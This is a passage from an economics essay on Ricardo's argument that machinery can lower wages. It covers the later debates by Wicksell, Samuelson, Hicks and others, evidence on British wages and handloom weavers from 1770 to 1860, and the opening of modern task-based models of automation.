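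If all ten owners changed over, output would fall from 1,000,000 to 775,000 shillings and half the workers would lose their jobs, as Ricardo feared. Wicksell replied that not all of them would change over. When the first owner dismisses 50 men, they compete for work elsewhere and the wage falls to 450 shillings in his figures. The other nine estates take on five men each, and the first owner takes back the remaining five.

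| | Workers | Output | Wages | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each estate before | 100 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Each crop estate after | 105 | 102,400 | 47,250 | 55,150 |
| The grazing estate after | 55 | 79,900 | 24,750 | 55,150 |
| All ten before | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| All ten after | 1,000 | 1,001,500 | 450,000 | 551,500 |

Crops and grazing now pay equally well, so no other owner has a reason to switch. Everybody is back at work, and output is slightly higher. Wicksell also proved algebraically that when the two methods pay equally, the country gets the largest output it can from its land and workers. But the wage has fallen by a tenth, and the owners have gained 51,500 shillings although output has grown by only 1,500.

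Wicksell therefore rejected Ricardo's conclusion about output but kept much of his conclusion about workers. As a rule of thumb, he suggested that wages will probably fall if an improvement leads employers to cut their workforce when no rise in wages has forced them to. He saw an example in the forest districts of Sweden, where a rise in the price of timber could lead landowners to plant trees on their fields. Forestry supports far fewer people than even the poorest farming, so wages fell while owners grew rich. Wicksell thought this a serious injustice, but he also thought it probably increased the nation's total product.

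### A hundred acres

Wicksell's result depends on how far wages can fall. Suppose a country has 100 acres and 100 workers. An acre with one worker yields 2 units of corn, and the wage is 1 unit, so the workers receive 100 units in total and the owners receive the other 100. A new method yields 1.2 units per acre with no labour.

At a wage of 1, an owner who switches to the new method receives 1.2 units from his acre instead of 1, so every owner switches. Output (Ricardo's "gross produce") falls from 200 to 120, while the owners' income (his "net produce") rises from 100 to 120.

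But there are now 100 people out of work, on land that could produce more with their help. Anybody who rents an acre for 1.2 units and hires a worker for 0.5 can grow 2 units and make a profit of 0.3. Others will do the same, and their competition for workers will raise the wage to 0.8, at which the two methods are equally profitable. All 100 workers then have jobs again. Output is back to 200, but wages total only 80.

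More generally, let an acre yield a units with one worker and b units by the new method. The most that an owner will pay a worker is a − b. At a given wage w, the new method is more profitable if b is greater than a − w, but it reduces output if b is less than a. Owners therefore gain by producing less whenever

a − w < b < a

At a wage of 1, this covers every new method that yields between 1 and 2 units per acre.

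The new method lowers wages here even if nobody uses it. Once an owner can get 1.2 units without labour, he will not pay a worker more than 0.8. Marx had made a similar point when he called machines a means of keeping wages from rising.

### Making up the workers' loss

Wicksell wanted to let wages fall and add to workers' incomes in other ways. Suppose the owners in the example must ensure that each worker receives 1 unit, through wages or poor relief. If the law fixes the wage at 1, the owners switch methods, produce 120 units, pay 100 in relief and keep 20. If the wage can fall to 0.8, they produce 200, pay 80 in wages and 20 in relief, and keep 100. Workers get the same amount either way, but the owners keep much more when the wage can fall.

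This restores everybody's original income but leaves nothing extra to share. In Wicksell's estates example, the owners could give workers back the 50,000 shillings they had lost and still be 1,500 shillings better off than before the invention. According to Humphrey (2004), in *Ricardo versus Wicksell on Job Losses and Technological Change*, Wicksell held that innovation benefits everybody if profit-sharing accompanies it.

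It is a good argument for transfers over a minimum wage, at least when employers can easily do without labour. But the owners have no reason to make these transfers voluntarily, since they keep more by refusing. Wicksell's precedent was the poor relief that supplemented low wages in England around 1800. Ricardo had opposed the poor laws because he thought they encouraged population growth, which would reduce wages further. Wicksell also blamed population growth for the slow improvement in workers' conditions, so he had some reason to share this worry.

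Wicksell returned to the subject in a 1923 manuscript, which the *Economic Journal* first published in 1981 with Jonung's (1981) *Introduction to "Ricardo on Machinery and the Present Unemployment"*.

### Samuelson's vindication

Wicksell assumed that the number of workers stays the same. In Ricardo's theory, it falls whenever the wage is below the natural wage. Suppose that the natural wage on the 100 acres is 1 unit and that nobody supplements the market wage of 0.8. The population then begins to shrink, and each worker lost reduces output by 0.8. If N workers remain, output is

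120 + 0.8N

| | Wage | Workers | Output | Total wages | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the invention | 1 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| After the wage falls | 0.8 | 100 | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| When half the workers remain | 0.8 | 50 | 160 | 40 | 120 |
| When none remain | – | 0 | 120 | 0 | 120 |

The American economist Paul Samuelson (1915–2009) defended Ricardo in *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery* (1988). He used an example with robots to argue that Wicksell was wrong to think that Pareto optimality, where nobody can gain without somebody else losing, rules out a fall in output. Competition can give a country the largest output possible for the workers it has, but it does not keep the number of workers from falling. Output can therefore fall, as Ricardo argued, even though everyone who is still alive can find work.

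The population disappears in this example only because the new method needs no labour. Wicksell's estates give a less extreme result. If 500 shillings is the natural wage, the population will shrink until the market wage returns to 500. At that wage an owner earns 52,500 shillings from grazing and 50,000 from crops, so all ten estates end up grazing. They employ 500 workers and produce output worth 775,000 shillings, of which the owners receive 525,000. Wicksell's figures thus lead to Ricardo's conclusion once population can respond to wages.

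Hansson (1983), in *Wicksell's Critique of Ricardo's Chapter "On Machinery"*, uses the dispute to illustrate the difference between classical and neoclassical methods. Ricardo took the wage as given and worked out how many people employers would hire, whereas Wicksell took the number of workers as given and worked out the wage at which employers would hire them all.

Samuelson combined the two methods by letting the wage fall at first and then recover as the population shrank. *Professor Samuelson on Sraffa and the classical economists* calls this interpretation highly questionable, because the classical economists accepted that unemployment could exist in normal competitive conditions. Ricardo's wording supports this criticism, since he wrote of people "thrown out of work" rather than working for less. But his conclusion about output holds in either case, because output falls immediately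 if wages do not fall, and later if they fall and the population shrinks.

### Is fixed capital to blame?

Samuelson defended Ricardo's conclusion but not all of his reasoning. In *La Falacia Clásica Clásica* (1994), a Spanish translation of "The Classical Classical Fallacy", he criticised the belief that fixed capital harms workers while circulating capital helps them. He found this belief in Barton, Ricardo, Mill and Marx, and traces of it in modern economists.

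His counterexample has four methods of growing corn on the same land. Each replaces the one before because it yields a higher rent. The wage is always 1, the rate of profit is zero, and population adjusts to the number of workers farmers need.

| Method | Kind of capital | Workers | Harvest | Capital used up | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Circulating | 100 | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| B | Fixed | 50 | 300 | 50 | 200 |
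| C | Circulating | 33 | 300 | 50 | 217 |
| D | Fixed | 200 | 600 | 67 | 333 |

The first machine, method B, halves the number of workers. Replacing it with circulating capital, method C, makes matters worse for workers, and the second machine, method D, then increases their number sixfold. Methods B and C need less labour to grow a given amount of corn. Method D needs as much labour as method A but only half as much land, so the same land can employ twice as many people. In these examples, the effect on employment depends on whether an invention saves labour or land, not on how long the capital lasts.

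The move from A to B also resembles Ricardo's example of the horses. Wages and rent together rise from 200 to 250, yet employment falls by half.

Labour-saving inventions do not always lower wages, even when the population is fixed. Suppose an invention lets each worker do the work of k workers. If employers' demand for labour has a constant elasticity e with respect to the wage, the wage changes by a factor of

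k^(1 − 1/e)

If each worker can do the work of two, the wage halves when e is 0.5 but rises by about 41% when e is 2. Samuelson put the dividing line at an elasticity of 1, the same as for employment in Ricardo's stocking trade. In Acemoglu and Johnson's account of automation, wages rise only if there are also new tasks or enough new jobs in related industries.

Samuelson's criticism is fair against Barton, who had measured the demand for labour by circulating capital. It is weaker against Ricardo's main example, because Samuelson's table compares settled positions and so leaves out the year in which workers build a machine instead of producing food. Ricardo also needed only one example to refute the belief that every profitable invention benefits workers. Samuelson acknowledged this, but thought it merely an accident that the example involved a machine.

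### Why the owner buys the machine

In Ricardo's account, the owner builds the machine for the extra profit that its first users make until competition lowers the price. Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, found another explanation for the owner's decision that fits Ricardo's figures exactly. In their explanation, the extra profit eventually becomes rent.

They assumed that corn comes from three qualities of land. For the same labour and equipment, the best yields 117.5 units, the next 80 and the worst 75. As in Ricardo's theory, the worst land determines the rate of profit, which is 10%. The new machine can be used only on the middle land. At the existing rent, a farmer who uses it earns an extra amount, A. Other farmers then bid for the land, and the rent rises until the landlord receives all of A. Nothing has changed on the worst land, so the rate of profit returns to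 10%. The farmer had a good reason to build the machine, even though he ends up with the same £2,000 as before.

The landlords can now spend A on luxuries, which may create new jobs. Freni and Salvadori worked out how large A must be for these jobs to replace those lost. The machine has reduced the yearly wage bill by £7,500. If making luxuries requires only labour, a manufacturer who pays £7,500 in wages must sell his goods for £8,250 to earn a 10% profit. Total employment therefore rises only if A is more than £8,250.

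That is more than half the £15,000 of goods the owner originally produced. The condition is much stricter if making luxuries also requires fixed capital, in the same proportion to labour as farming does. Farmers can then supply the landlords by moving capital out of corn, without employing more people. Freni and Salvadori found that total employment is then certain to rise only if A exceeds £165,000, eleven times the original output. Landlords' spending on luxuries is therefore unlikely to re-employ everyone.

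Their version of Ricardo's clothier confirms that the lost jobs are the ones his machine replaces. The clothier and a farmer each begin with £20,000 and together pay £26,000 in wages. After the clothier builds his machine, the farmer moves part of his capital into making cloth but still employs as many people as before. Total wages fall by £7,500 to £18,500, entirely because the clothier pays less in wages.

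This second example is less satisfactory. Workers wear cloth, so a machine that made cloth cheaper would raise the rate of profit in every trade, but Ricardo's figures keep it at 10%. His figures are exactly right only if the new method is no more profitable than the old one at existing prices. Freni and Salvadori admit that this condition is too restrictive and treat the example as an approximation for machines that are only slightly better.

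In their corn example, the machine also leaves room for later growth, because the same total capital now needs only 4,200 units of the worst land instead of 8,450. The country can therefore accumulate capital for longer before it has to farm still poorer land and profits begin to fall. They also considered gradual adoption, in which the first farmers to use the machine keep their extra profits for a time and can invest them. More people then have work in the end than after a sudden change, though probably still fewer than before the machine.

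### Hicks and the passage between techniques

John Hicks (1904–1989), a British economist, thought the harm could be temporary. He studied how an economy moves from one technique to another, a process he called the traverse. Amendola and Gaffard (2009), in *Revisiting the 'machinery effect'*, explain that he divided production into a period of construction, when employers pay wages but have nothing to sell, and then a period of use. A technique that takes more labour to build can therefore reduce output for several years, even if it eventually produces much more.

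The following figures are invented. A country has 100 machines, each of which lasts ten years and produces 10 quarters of corn a year. Ten workers can build a machine in a year, and eight are needed to operate one. Ten machines wear out each year, so 100 workers build replacements while 800 operate the 100 machines in use. Each worker earns 1 quarter a year, and the owners consume the remaining 100 quarters.

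A new kind of machine then takes 20 workers to build but only four to operate. It returns 6 quarters a year on an outlay of 20, while the old kind returns 2 on an outlay of 10, so owners build only the new kind. At first, however, they still have only 100 quarters a year for building. They can replace only five of the first ten machines that wear out. If the wage stays at 1 and the owners go on consuming 100 quarters a year and invest everything else, the change proceeds as follows:

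| Year | Old machines | New machines | Output | Workers employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 4 | 70 | 17 | 867 | 767 |
| 7 | 40 | 41 | 813 | 713 |
| 10 | 10 | 83 | 934 | 834 |
| 12 | 0 | 126 | 1,257 | 1,157 |

Employment falls by about a fifth over six years and does not recover until the eleventh. It then passes its old level because the new machines leave much more corn to invest. Hicks assumed a constant real wage, as this example does. If all 900 workers instead shared the wages paid in the seventh year, each would receive about 0.79 quarters.

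The recovery depends on the owners' saving. If they spend only 100 quarters a year on building and consume the rest of their gains, the country will eventually have just 50 machines and 300 workers, and the loss of jobs will be permanent. The owners will then consume 200 quarters a year instead of 100. Hicks ensured a recovery by assuming that all output not needed for existing production or other consumption would go into starting new production. Ricardo also relied on saving, but said less about how long the recovery would take.

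Hicks suggested several ways to ease the transition, such as borrowing from abroad, drawing on stocks of finished goods and temporarily reducing consumption. In the example, foreign loans of 180 quarters over the first three years would let the owners replace every worn-out machine and keep output at 1,000.

Samuelson objected that Hicks's machines should raise wages at first. If new machines take more labour to build, their construction draws workers away from growing corn and makes farm labour scarcer. Whether wages rise at first depends on who pays for the additional building. In the example, they rise if the country borrows, because construction in the first year then employs 200 people instead of 100, but not if the owners have only their usual 100 quarters to spend.

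Amendola and Gaffard also defended the wages fund against Samuelson. They argued that he mistook it for a stock of goods separate from other capital, while the classical economists meant capital that could still be spent on either wages or machines. They concluded that unemployment during the passage comes from poor coordination between investment and output, which credit and suitable policies can improve. Their argument is a persuasive defence of Hicks's approach, but it does not restore the rule that fixed capital is worse for workers than circulating capital, since Samuelson's counterexample still holds.

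### The Ricardo effect

Ricardo had also written that employers often cannot use machinery until wages rise. The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992) used this idea in his theory of booms and slumps and made it the subject of *The Ricardo Effect* (1942). He observed that many economists had relied on it but none had explained it adequately.

In Ricardo's main argument, as in the £20,000 example, a new machine reduces the demand for labour. In the Ricardo effect, wages rise first, and this leads employers to adopt a machine they already know about. Suppose that on the 100 acres the wage is 0.7 and everybody knows the method that needs no labour. Owners begin to use it only if a shortage of labour pushes the wage above 0.8, and the workers they discharge then bring the wage back down to 0.8. The method stops the wage from rising further but does not push it below the original 0.7.

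Amendola and Gaffard report that the economist Walter Eltis thought this was probably what Ricardo mainly had in mind. Machinery of this kind cannot cause a lasting decline in employment, because its use depends on high wages. Amendola and Gaffard disagree with Eltis about what Ricardo meant, and the chapter supports them. Ricardo did discuss the effect of rising wages, but in his main example jobs disappear without any rise in wages.

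Higher wages do not always favour machinery, either. Machines are products of labour and capital, so their prices change when wages and profits change. Freni and Salvadori cite Hagemann and Kurz's comparison of two techniques, in which a higher wage leads employers to choose the one that uses less capital. *Technical Change, Effective Demand and Employment* draws on criticisms of this kind to argue that markets need not re-employ displaced workers, since lower wages may not lead employers to choose methods that need more labour. Wicksell avoided this difficulty by considering only land and labour in his example, so his argument is more secure for farms than for factories that use a lot of machinery.

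### What decides the result

Whether Ricardo's argument is sound depends partly on the period considered. In the year after Ricardo's owner builds his machine, he has £5,500 to pay in wages. If he employed all 650 men, he could pay them about £8 10s. each instead of £20. Wicksell's solution would help them little that year, because few could live on such a wage without poor relief. Over the following years, employment depends mainly on how much the owners save and how much of those savings they spend on wages.

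Over a generation or more, the outcome depends on the natural wage. If workers can live and raise families on the lower wage, or if somebody makes up the difference, Wicksell is right that competition will maintain total output. Otherwise, the population will be smaller than it would have been, and output can fall as Ricardo said. Britain's population was growing quickly when Ricardo wrote, so there this could only have meant slower growth, not a decline.

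Ricardo's argument that machinery can harm workers is therefore sound. It does not depend on irrational employers or unsold goods, and even if Wicksell's objection is correct, wages still fall. But workers as a class suffer lasting harm only if new saving, or inventions that save land, do not make up the loss. Ricardo expected saving to make it up, but his theory cannot be used to determine whether it did.

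## What happened to British wages, 1770 to 1860

The wages of cotton handloom weavers collapsed, but most of the fall came before there were enough power looms to explain it. These weavers are the best-known workers of the classical economists' time to have lost their living to a machine. In Britain as a whole, real wages hardly rose before 1815. Historians still disagree about how much workers gained over the next few decades, and about whether labour's share of national income fell.

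### Weavers' wages and numbers

Machinery at first made the weavers prosperous. In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795 it took 300, and the cheap yarn increased demand for weavers. Many former spinners took up weaving, which Acemoglu and Johnson describe as easy to learn and possible to do at home with little equipment. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, reports that a weaver's weekly earnings rose from 75 pence in 1770 to a peak of 276 in 1805. Up to this point, the industry's history supports Say and McCulloch, who expected a cheaper product to create more work than the machine destroyed.

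The weekly wage was still 240 pence, or £1, in 1806. It fell to 99 pence by 1820 and 75 by 1830, which was no more than a weaver had earned sixty years before. Factory workers in cotton earned about 120 pence in both 1806 and 1820. The number of weavers nevertheless kept growing until 1820, and it did not fall much until the 1830s:

| Year | Handloom weavers | Factory workers in cotton | Both | Power looms |
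|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 | 274,000 | Very few |
| 1813 | 212,000 | 107,000 | 319,000 | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 | 366,000 | 14,150 |
| 1833 | 213,000 | 208,000 | 421,000 | 100,000 |
| 1850 | 40,000 | 331,000 | 371,000 | – |
| 1862 | 3,000 | 452,000 | 455,000 | – |

In 1910 the statistician George Henry Wood compiled the figures for wages and numbers of workers. The counts of power looms seem to come from an official inquiry into the weavers' distress. Wood's wages are less exact than they look, because employers paid weavers by the piece, and the recorded rates don't show how much cloth a weaver made. In the 1790s a weaver might work four days a week, while by the 1830s people commonly described weavers working fourteen to sixteen hours a day, six days a week. If these accounts are right, pay per hour fell even further than the weekly wage. But much of the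 evidence comes from inquiries that Parliament held because weavers had petitioned for help, so witnesses had a reason to exaggerate.

Other records confirm the fall. A weaving family of six near Colne, in Lancashire, could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814, 23 in 1820 and 12 in 1833. After paying for loom repairs and rent, they had about 47, 18 and 8 shillings left. A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated that a weaver's weekly income would buy 281 pounds of food in 1797–1804 and 103 pounds in 1818–1825, taking an average across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

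### How much the power loom explains

Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the collapse mainly to the power loom, but the timing does not support this for the years before 1820. Piece rates for muslin at Bolton were falling soon after 1800, when people still wove almost all cotton by hand. The average wage across the industry was 150 pence in 1815, which implies that a handloom weaver then earned roughly 165. More than half of the fall between 1806 and 1820 had therefore happened by 1815, and in 1813 the country had only 2,400 power looms.

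There were still too few power looms in 1820 to hold down wages much. If each did the work of three handlooms, as Babbage estimated, the 14,150 in use equalled about 42,000 handlooms, or 15% of the country's cotton-weaving capacity. Marx pointed out that employers can use a machine to hold down wages even before they install it, but this threat was weak at first because the early power looms were hardly faster than a handloom.

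A better explanation for the early fall is that too many people became weavers. Their number grew by 30% between 1806 and 1820 while their wage fell by 59%. If machines had simply reduced the demand for weavers, their number should have fallen too. Anyone who could get a loom could enter the trade. As piece rates fell, families probably wove more cloth to make up the lost income, which would have pushed rates down further.

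Returning soldiers may have made this worse. Ricardo blamed low wages after the war on the discharge of soldiers and sailors, and the Colne family's earnings fell by more than half between 1814 and 1817. But trade was also depressed in those years, so the two causes are hard to separate. Neither explains why weavers' wages had already fallen so far during the war.

The power loom hurt handloom weavers much more after 1820. By the mid-1820s it could weave up to seven and a half times as fast as a handloom, and a boy minding two power looms could do the work of fifteen weavers. Handloom weavers' wages never recovered, and within forty years the trade had almost disappeared.

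Babbage printed a count from Stockport, near Manchester, that shows the change in a single town:

| Stockport | 1822 | 1832 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 2,800 | 800 |
| Power-loom weavers | 657 | 3,059 |
| People preparing the warp for the looms | 98 | 388 |
| All workers | 3,555 | 4,247 |
| Power looms | 1,970 | 9,177 |

Employment rose by 19%, but Stockport could weave more than three times as much cloth if, as Babbage estimated, each power loom did the work of three handlooms. The town may also have taken some of this work from other places.

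The national figures give some support to the compensation theory. Between 1820 and 1850, the industry lost 200,000 handloom weavers and gained 205,000 factory workers. But this took thirty years, and the factories mostly hired women and young people, who were cheaper than grown men. Some weavers also refused factory work because they would have lost control over their hours. Babbage's view that the new jobs often go to different people, after considerable suffering, fits the weavers better than McCulloch's confidence that they could easily change trades.

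Other workers did not gain what the weavers lost, although Senior's reasoning about the corkscrew-makers suggests that they would. Lancashire coal miners earned about the same money wage in 1822 as in 1800. The money wages of builders and farm labourers rose, but only about as much as prices.

### Engels' pause

In *The Condition of the Working Class in England in 1844*, Friedrich Engels described manufacturers growing rich while their workers stayed poor. The economic historian Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, argued that Engels was largely right about the decades before he wrote. Allen estimated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 and the average real wage by only 12%. Over the next sixty years output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. The table gives his estimates of growth per year:

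| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

He also estimated the shares of national income. The share of wages fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth, while the share of profits rose from 20% to over 40%. Rent's share declined throughout. The rate of profit rose from about 10% to more than 20%.

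These shares depend heavily on the wage figures. Allen multiplied the average wage by the number of workers, multiplied the average rent by the area of farmland, and counted all remaining income as profit. If his estimate of total wages is too low, his estimate of profits is too high by the same amount.

His explanation is that British industry needed more capital than it had. He treated better technology as something that makes each worker count for more, much as if the workforce had grown. More effective workers need more machines, buildings and houses, and Allen calculated that Britain had little scope to use labour in place of capital. Capital therefore became scarce and profits rose. Since workers saved almost nothing, investment depended on profits and rents. He estimated that

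investment as a share of income = 0.196 × profit share + 0.138 × rent share

so moving income from workers to capitalists increased investment. It rose from about 6% of national income in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s. By the middle of the century, the country had enough capital for its new methods, and wages began to rise with output.

This is close to what Ricardo and Mill expected, since both relied on saving out of higher profits to make up for the harm machinery did to workers. In Allen's account, saving did make up for it, but only after about half a century. Allen's figures fit Ricardo's theory of rent and profit much less well. Ricardo expected growth to favour landlords eventually, but the rate of profit doubled and rent's share of income fell by more than half.

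In Allen's account, Marx was half right. Technical progress shifted income from workers to capitalists, but the capitalists invested enough of it to end the stagnation of wages.

Allen's model reproduces the pause, but to fit the model he set profits at 10% of income in 1770 and 32% in 1860, both well below the shares he estimated from the historical data. The model therefore shows that scarce capital could have caused the pause, but not that it did.

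### Allen, Clark and the price of bread

The economic historian Gregory Clark reached a much more optimistic conclusion. In *The macroeconomic aggregates for England, 1209–2008* (2010), he found that real wages grew faster than output per person during the Industrial Revolution, and that until recently unskilled workers had gained more than anyone else from modern growth. His earlier study of building workers, *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (2005), found no trend in real wages before 1800, so the improvement in his series comes after that date.

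Historians differ widely about the rise in real wages between 1780 and 1840:

| Series | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Charles Feinstein | 12% |
| Robert Allen | 18% |
| Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
| Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

Clark and Allen hardly disagree about money wages, because Allen took his from Feinstein, whose figures are very similar to Clark's. They disagree about what those wages would buy, and the difference matters most after 1815. Between 1815 and 1851, real wages rise by 51% in Clark's series and by 25% in Allen's. If money wages were the same in both, Clark's price index must have fallen about 17% further than Allen's.

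Bread is the main reason, because it took a large part of a working family's budget. Shops charged less for bread than the price of wheat would suggest, and Clark suspected that bakers were selling worse loaves. He therefore ignored the recorded bread prices and used the price of wheat to calculate what bread of constant quality should have cost. Allen used the recorded prices. He pointed out that they were for a legally defined standard loaf, and that bread could become cheaper relative to wheat for other reasons, such as improved milling and the less generous mark-ups that magistrates could grant bakers after 1757.

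Clark and Allen also disagreed about how much bread people bought. In 2005 Clark gave bread 18.5% of the budget, partly because he relied on a political pamphlet of 1734. Allen gave bread and flour 28.5% and checked this against the country's wheat supply. Clark's figure implied that people ate far less wheat than was available. He later raised bread's share substantially but still inferred the price of bread from that of wheat.

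Allen accepted some of Clark's other changes, including better figures for house rents. In *Pessimism preserved*, he combined what he considered the best parts of Clark's index and Feinstein's, and the result was much closer to Feinstein's. Allen's case on bread is stronger than Clark's, since he used prices that people actually paid and Clark had no direct evidence that loaves got worse.

Clark's claim that workers gained more than anyone else also depends on his estimate that output per person grew by only 29% between 1760 and 1860, compared with the usual estimate of 73%. Clark believed that the early income-tax returns, on which others had relied, missed a great deal of income from property. Allen replied that Clark had measured rents from new leases, which rise before other rents when prices are rising, and so had overstated income around 1800. Several estimates of national income made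 at the time were also close to the usual figure. Even with Clark's prices, Allen found a pause in real wage growth, though a milder one.

### Did the labour share fall?

Crafts accepted Allen's wage figures but denied that labour's share had fallen. He first corrected the comparison that made the pause famous, between a 46% rise in output per worker from 1780 to 1840 and a 12% rise in real wages. Allen's own method gave a 39% rise in output per worker. The 12% rise in wages came from Feinstein's price index, while Allen's own index gave 18%. With these corrections, output per worker outgrew real wages by about 18% over the sixty years, rather than 30%.

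More importantly, Allen had adjusted wages and output using different sets of prices. He adjusted wages for the prices of what workers bought, which was mostly food, and output for the prices of everything Britain produced, including cotton goods that were rapidly becoming cheaper. Suppose a weaver makes 10 yards of cloth, which sell for £1 a yard, and his employer pays him £6. Output per worker then doubles to 20 yards and the price halves, so the cloth still sells for £10. If the wage stays at £6 and the price of bread does not change, the weaver can buy no more bread than before, although he makes twice as much cloth. His wage is still 60% of the value of the cloth, and the gain has gone to people who buy cloth, many of them abroad.

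To calculate the labour share, Crafts therefore divided money wages by the prices of what Britain produced. Measured this way, wages rose by 40% between 1770 and 1840, nearly as much as output per worker, which rose by 44%. Measured by what they would buy, they rose by only 27%. The following table compares his estimates of the labour share with Clark's and with decade averages of Allen's:

| Year | Allen | Crafts | Clark |
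|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 56.5% | 61.0% | 58.4% |
| 1800 | 55.8% | 55.8% | 57.7% |
| 1830 | 49.9% | 60.7% | 62.4% |
| 1860 | 44.4% | 60.2% | 65.1% |

The evidence seems to favour Crafts. An independent estimate of the labour share in 1856 is 57.8%, much closer to his figure than to Allen's. Allen himself found in 2019, using tables from the period that list incomes by social class, that the share was 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846. However, his 2009 paper also includes a calculation from money incomes, which avoids the problem of prices and still shows labour's share falling, from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841.

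In Crafts's estimates, the profit share still rises, from 17% in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but almost all of the gain comes from the landlords' share, which falls from 22% to 8.5%. If he is right, Marx's theory of relative surplus value fits this period badly, because the labour share did not fall during mechanisation. Ricardo's expectation that landlords would gain most from growth also fits badly.

### Population and slow progress

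Population growth is a rival explanation for the slow rise in living standards. It accelerated from about 0.4% a year before 1770 to 1.1% in the fifty years after. Crafts cites estimates that the older British economy could have absorbed population growth of slightly less than 0.5% a year without a fall in wages. By 1820 the population was about 35% larger than it would have been at that rate, which in earlier centuries would have reduced real wages by about 25%. Instead, real wages rose by 12% between 1770 and 1820. This suggests that new methods and new capital were already helping workers, even if mostly by preventing a fall in wages.

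Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, attribute the stagnation of real wages in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries to rapid population growth. They estimate that productivity grew by 2% a decade between 1600 and 1800 and by 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860. But they find that population affected wages too weakly to keep them at a fixed minimum. This finding is closer to Ricardo's view that the market wage could stay above the natural wage for a long time than to the strictest reading of Malthus.

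When Allen removed population growth from his model, Engels' pause disappeared, and wages rose along with output. He did not think population growth was a sufficient cause, because the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages rose strongly.

Machines probably affected average wages less than Ricardo's critics or supporters supposed, because most people did not yet work with them. Textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13% of the workforce in 1851. Crafts estimates that steam power added only 0.02 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker between 1800 and 1830. The weavers' experience was therefore compatible with slow improvement elsewhere.

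### Testing Ricardo's model

Fiaschi and Signorino used Allen's figures to test the corn model and its rule that the profit share is the rate of profit times the labour share. The model fails badly, and the error grows with time:

| | 1770 | 1860 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of profit | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Labour share | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Profit share the model predicts | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Profit share in Allen's estimates | 0.2 | Over 0.4 |
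| Rent share the model predicts | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Rent share in Allen's estimates | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The fault lies in leaving out fixed capital. Let q be the value of fixed capital for each pound of yearly wages. In the simplest form of Fiaschi and Signorino's second model,

profit share = r × (1 + q) × labour share

which has the same form as Marx's equation for the rate of profit. With q at 2.3, the prediction for 1770 is 0.1 × 3.3 × 0.6, or about 0.2, as in Allen's figures.

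They chose 2.3 to match the figures for 1770, and some value of q would match any set of figures, so the improved fit is not independent evidence for Ricardo's theory. It is more informative that q needed to rise only slightly in later years, reaching 2.9 in 1900. Crafts's estimates of profits and wages imply a lower ratio, of about 1.9 in 1770 and 2.1 in 1860. Marx was therefore right that fixed capital grew relative to wages, but in the country as a whole it grew much less than he supposed it had in cotton spinning. Barton's point also stands, since most capital was already in a form that did not pay wages.

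Fiaschi and Signorino also question Ricardo's view that rising wages led employers to buy machines. They agree that employers compare the cost of machines with the cost of labour, but they argue that British real wages hardly rose in the early decades of industrialisation and that machines became cheaper instead.

Fiaschi and Signorino's objection is less damaging for the years before 1815 than they suggest. An employer compares the price of a machine with the money wage, which can rise even when the real wage does not. Builders' daily money wages rose from 23 pence in the 1780s to 44 in the 1810s. Fiaschi and Signorino also give no figures for the price of machines.

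The power loom's rising productivity explains its spread better than high wages do. Builders' wages were no higher in the 1840s than in the 1810s, and handloom weavers were becoming cheaper to employ. Manufacturers still increased the number of power looms from 14,150 in 1820 to 100,000 in 1833, because one loom could by then do the work of several handloom weavers.

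## From the classical machine to models of automation and AI

Economists who study automation today mostly accept Ricardo's conclusion that a profitable machine can lower wages, but they have dropped the wages fund from which he derived it. In a widely used theory, machines take over some of the tasks that people do, and wages depend on the value of the tasks that remain. Several economists have recently returned to Ricardo's chapter to ask how AI will affect wages.

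### The task model

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed this theory in papers published from 2018 onwards. They started from the fact that technology rarely replaces a whole job at once, as *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay from the American think tank EIG, explains. To make a car, a firm has to design it, buy parts, weld them and so on, and it can give each task to people or machines.

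In the simplest version, every task earns an equal part of what customers spend. Machines do a share I of the tasks and people do the rest, so wages make up 1 − I of all income. If output is Y and there are L workers, the wage is

w = (1 − I)Y / L

When I rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the labour share falls from 60% to 50%. The wage rises only if output grows by more than 20%, because 50% of 1,200 equals 60% of 1,000.

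How much output grows depends on how much cheaper the machines are than the people they replace. Let K be the number of machines, and let a and b be what one machine and one worker can produce at any task. If firms spread the machines evenly over their tasks and the workers evenly over theirs, output is

Y = (aK/I)^I × (bL/(1 − I))^(1 − I)

The table applies this formula to an invented economy in which I rises from 0.4 to 0.5. Before the change, machines could do the newly automated tasks at half the cost of labour, or an eighth in the last row.

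| Case | Output | Workers | Wage | Labour share | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 100 | 6.00 | 60% | 400 |
| Half the cost, wage free to fall | 1,050 | 100 | 5.25 | 50% | 525 |
| Half the cost, wage fixed at 6 | 919 | 77 | 6.00 | 50% | 459 |
| Half the cost, 72% more capital | 1,378 | 100 | 6.89 | 50% | 689 |
| An eighth of the cost, wage free to change | 1,206 | 100 | 6.03 | 50% | 603 |

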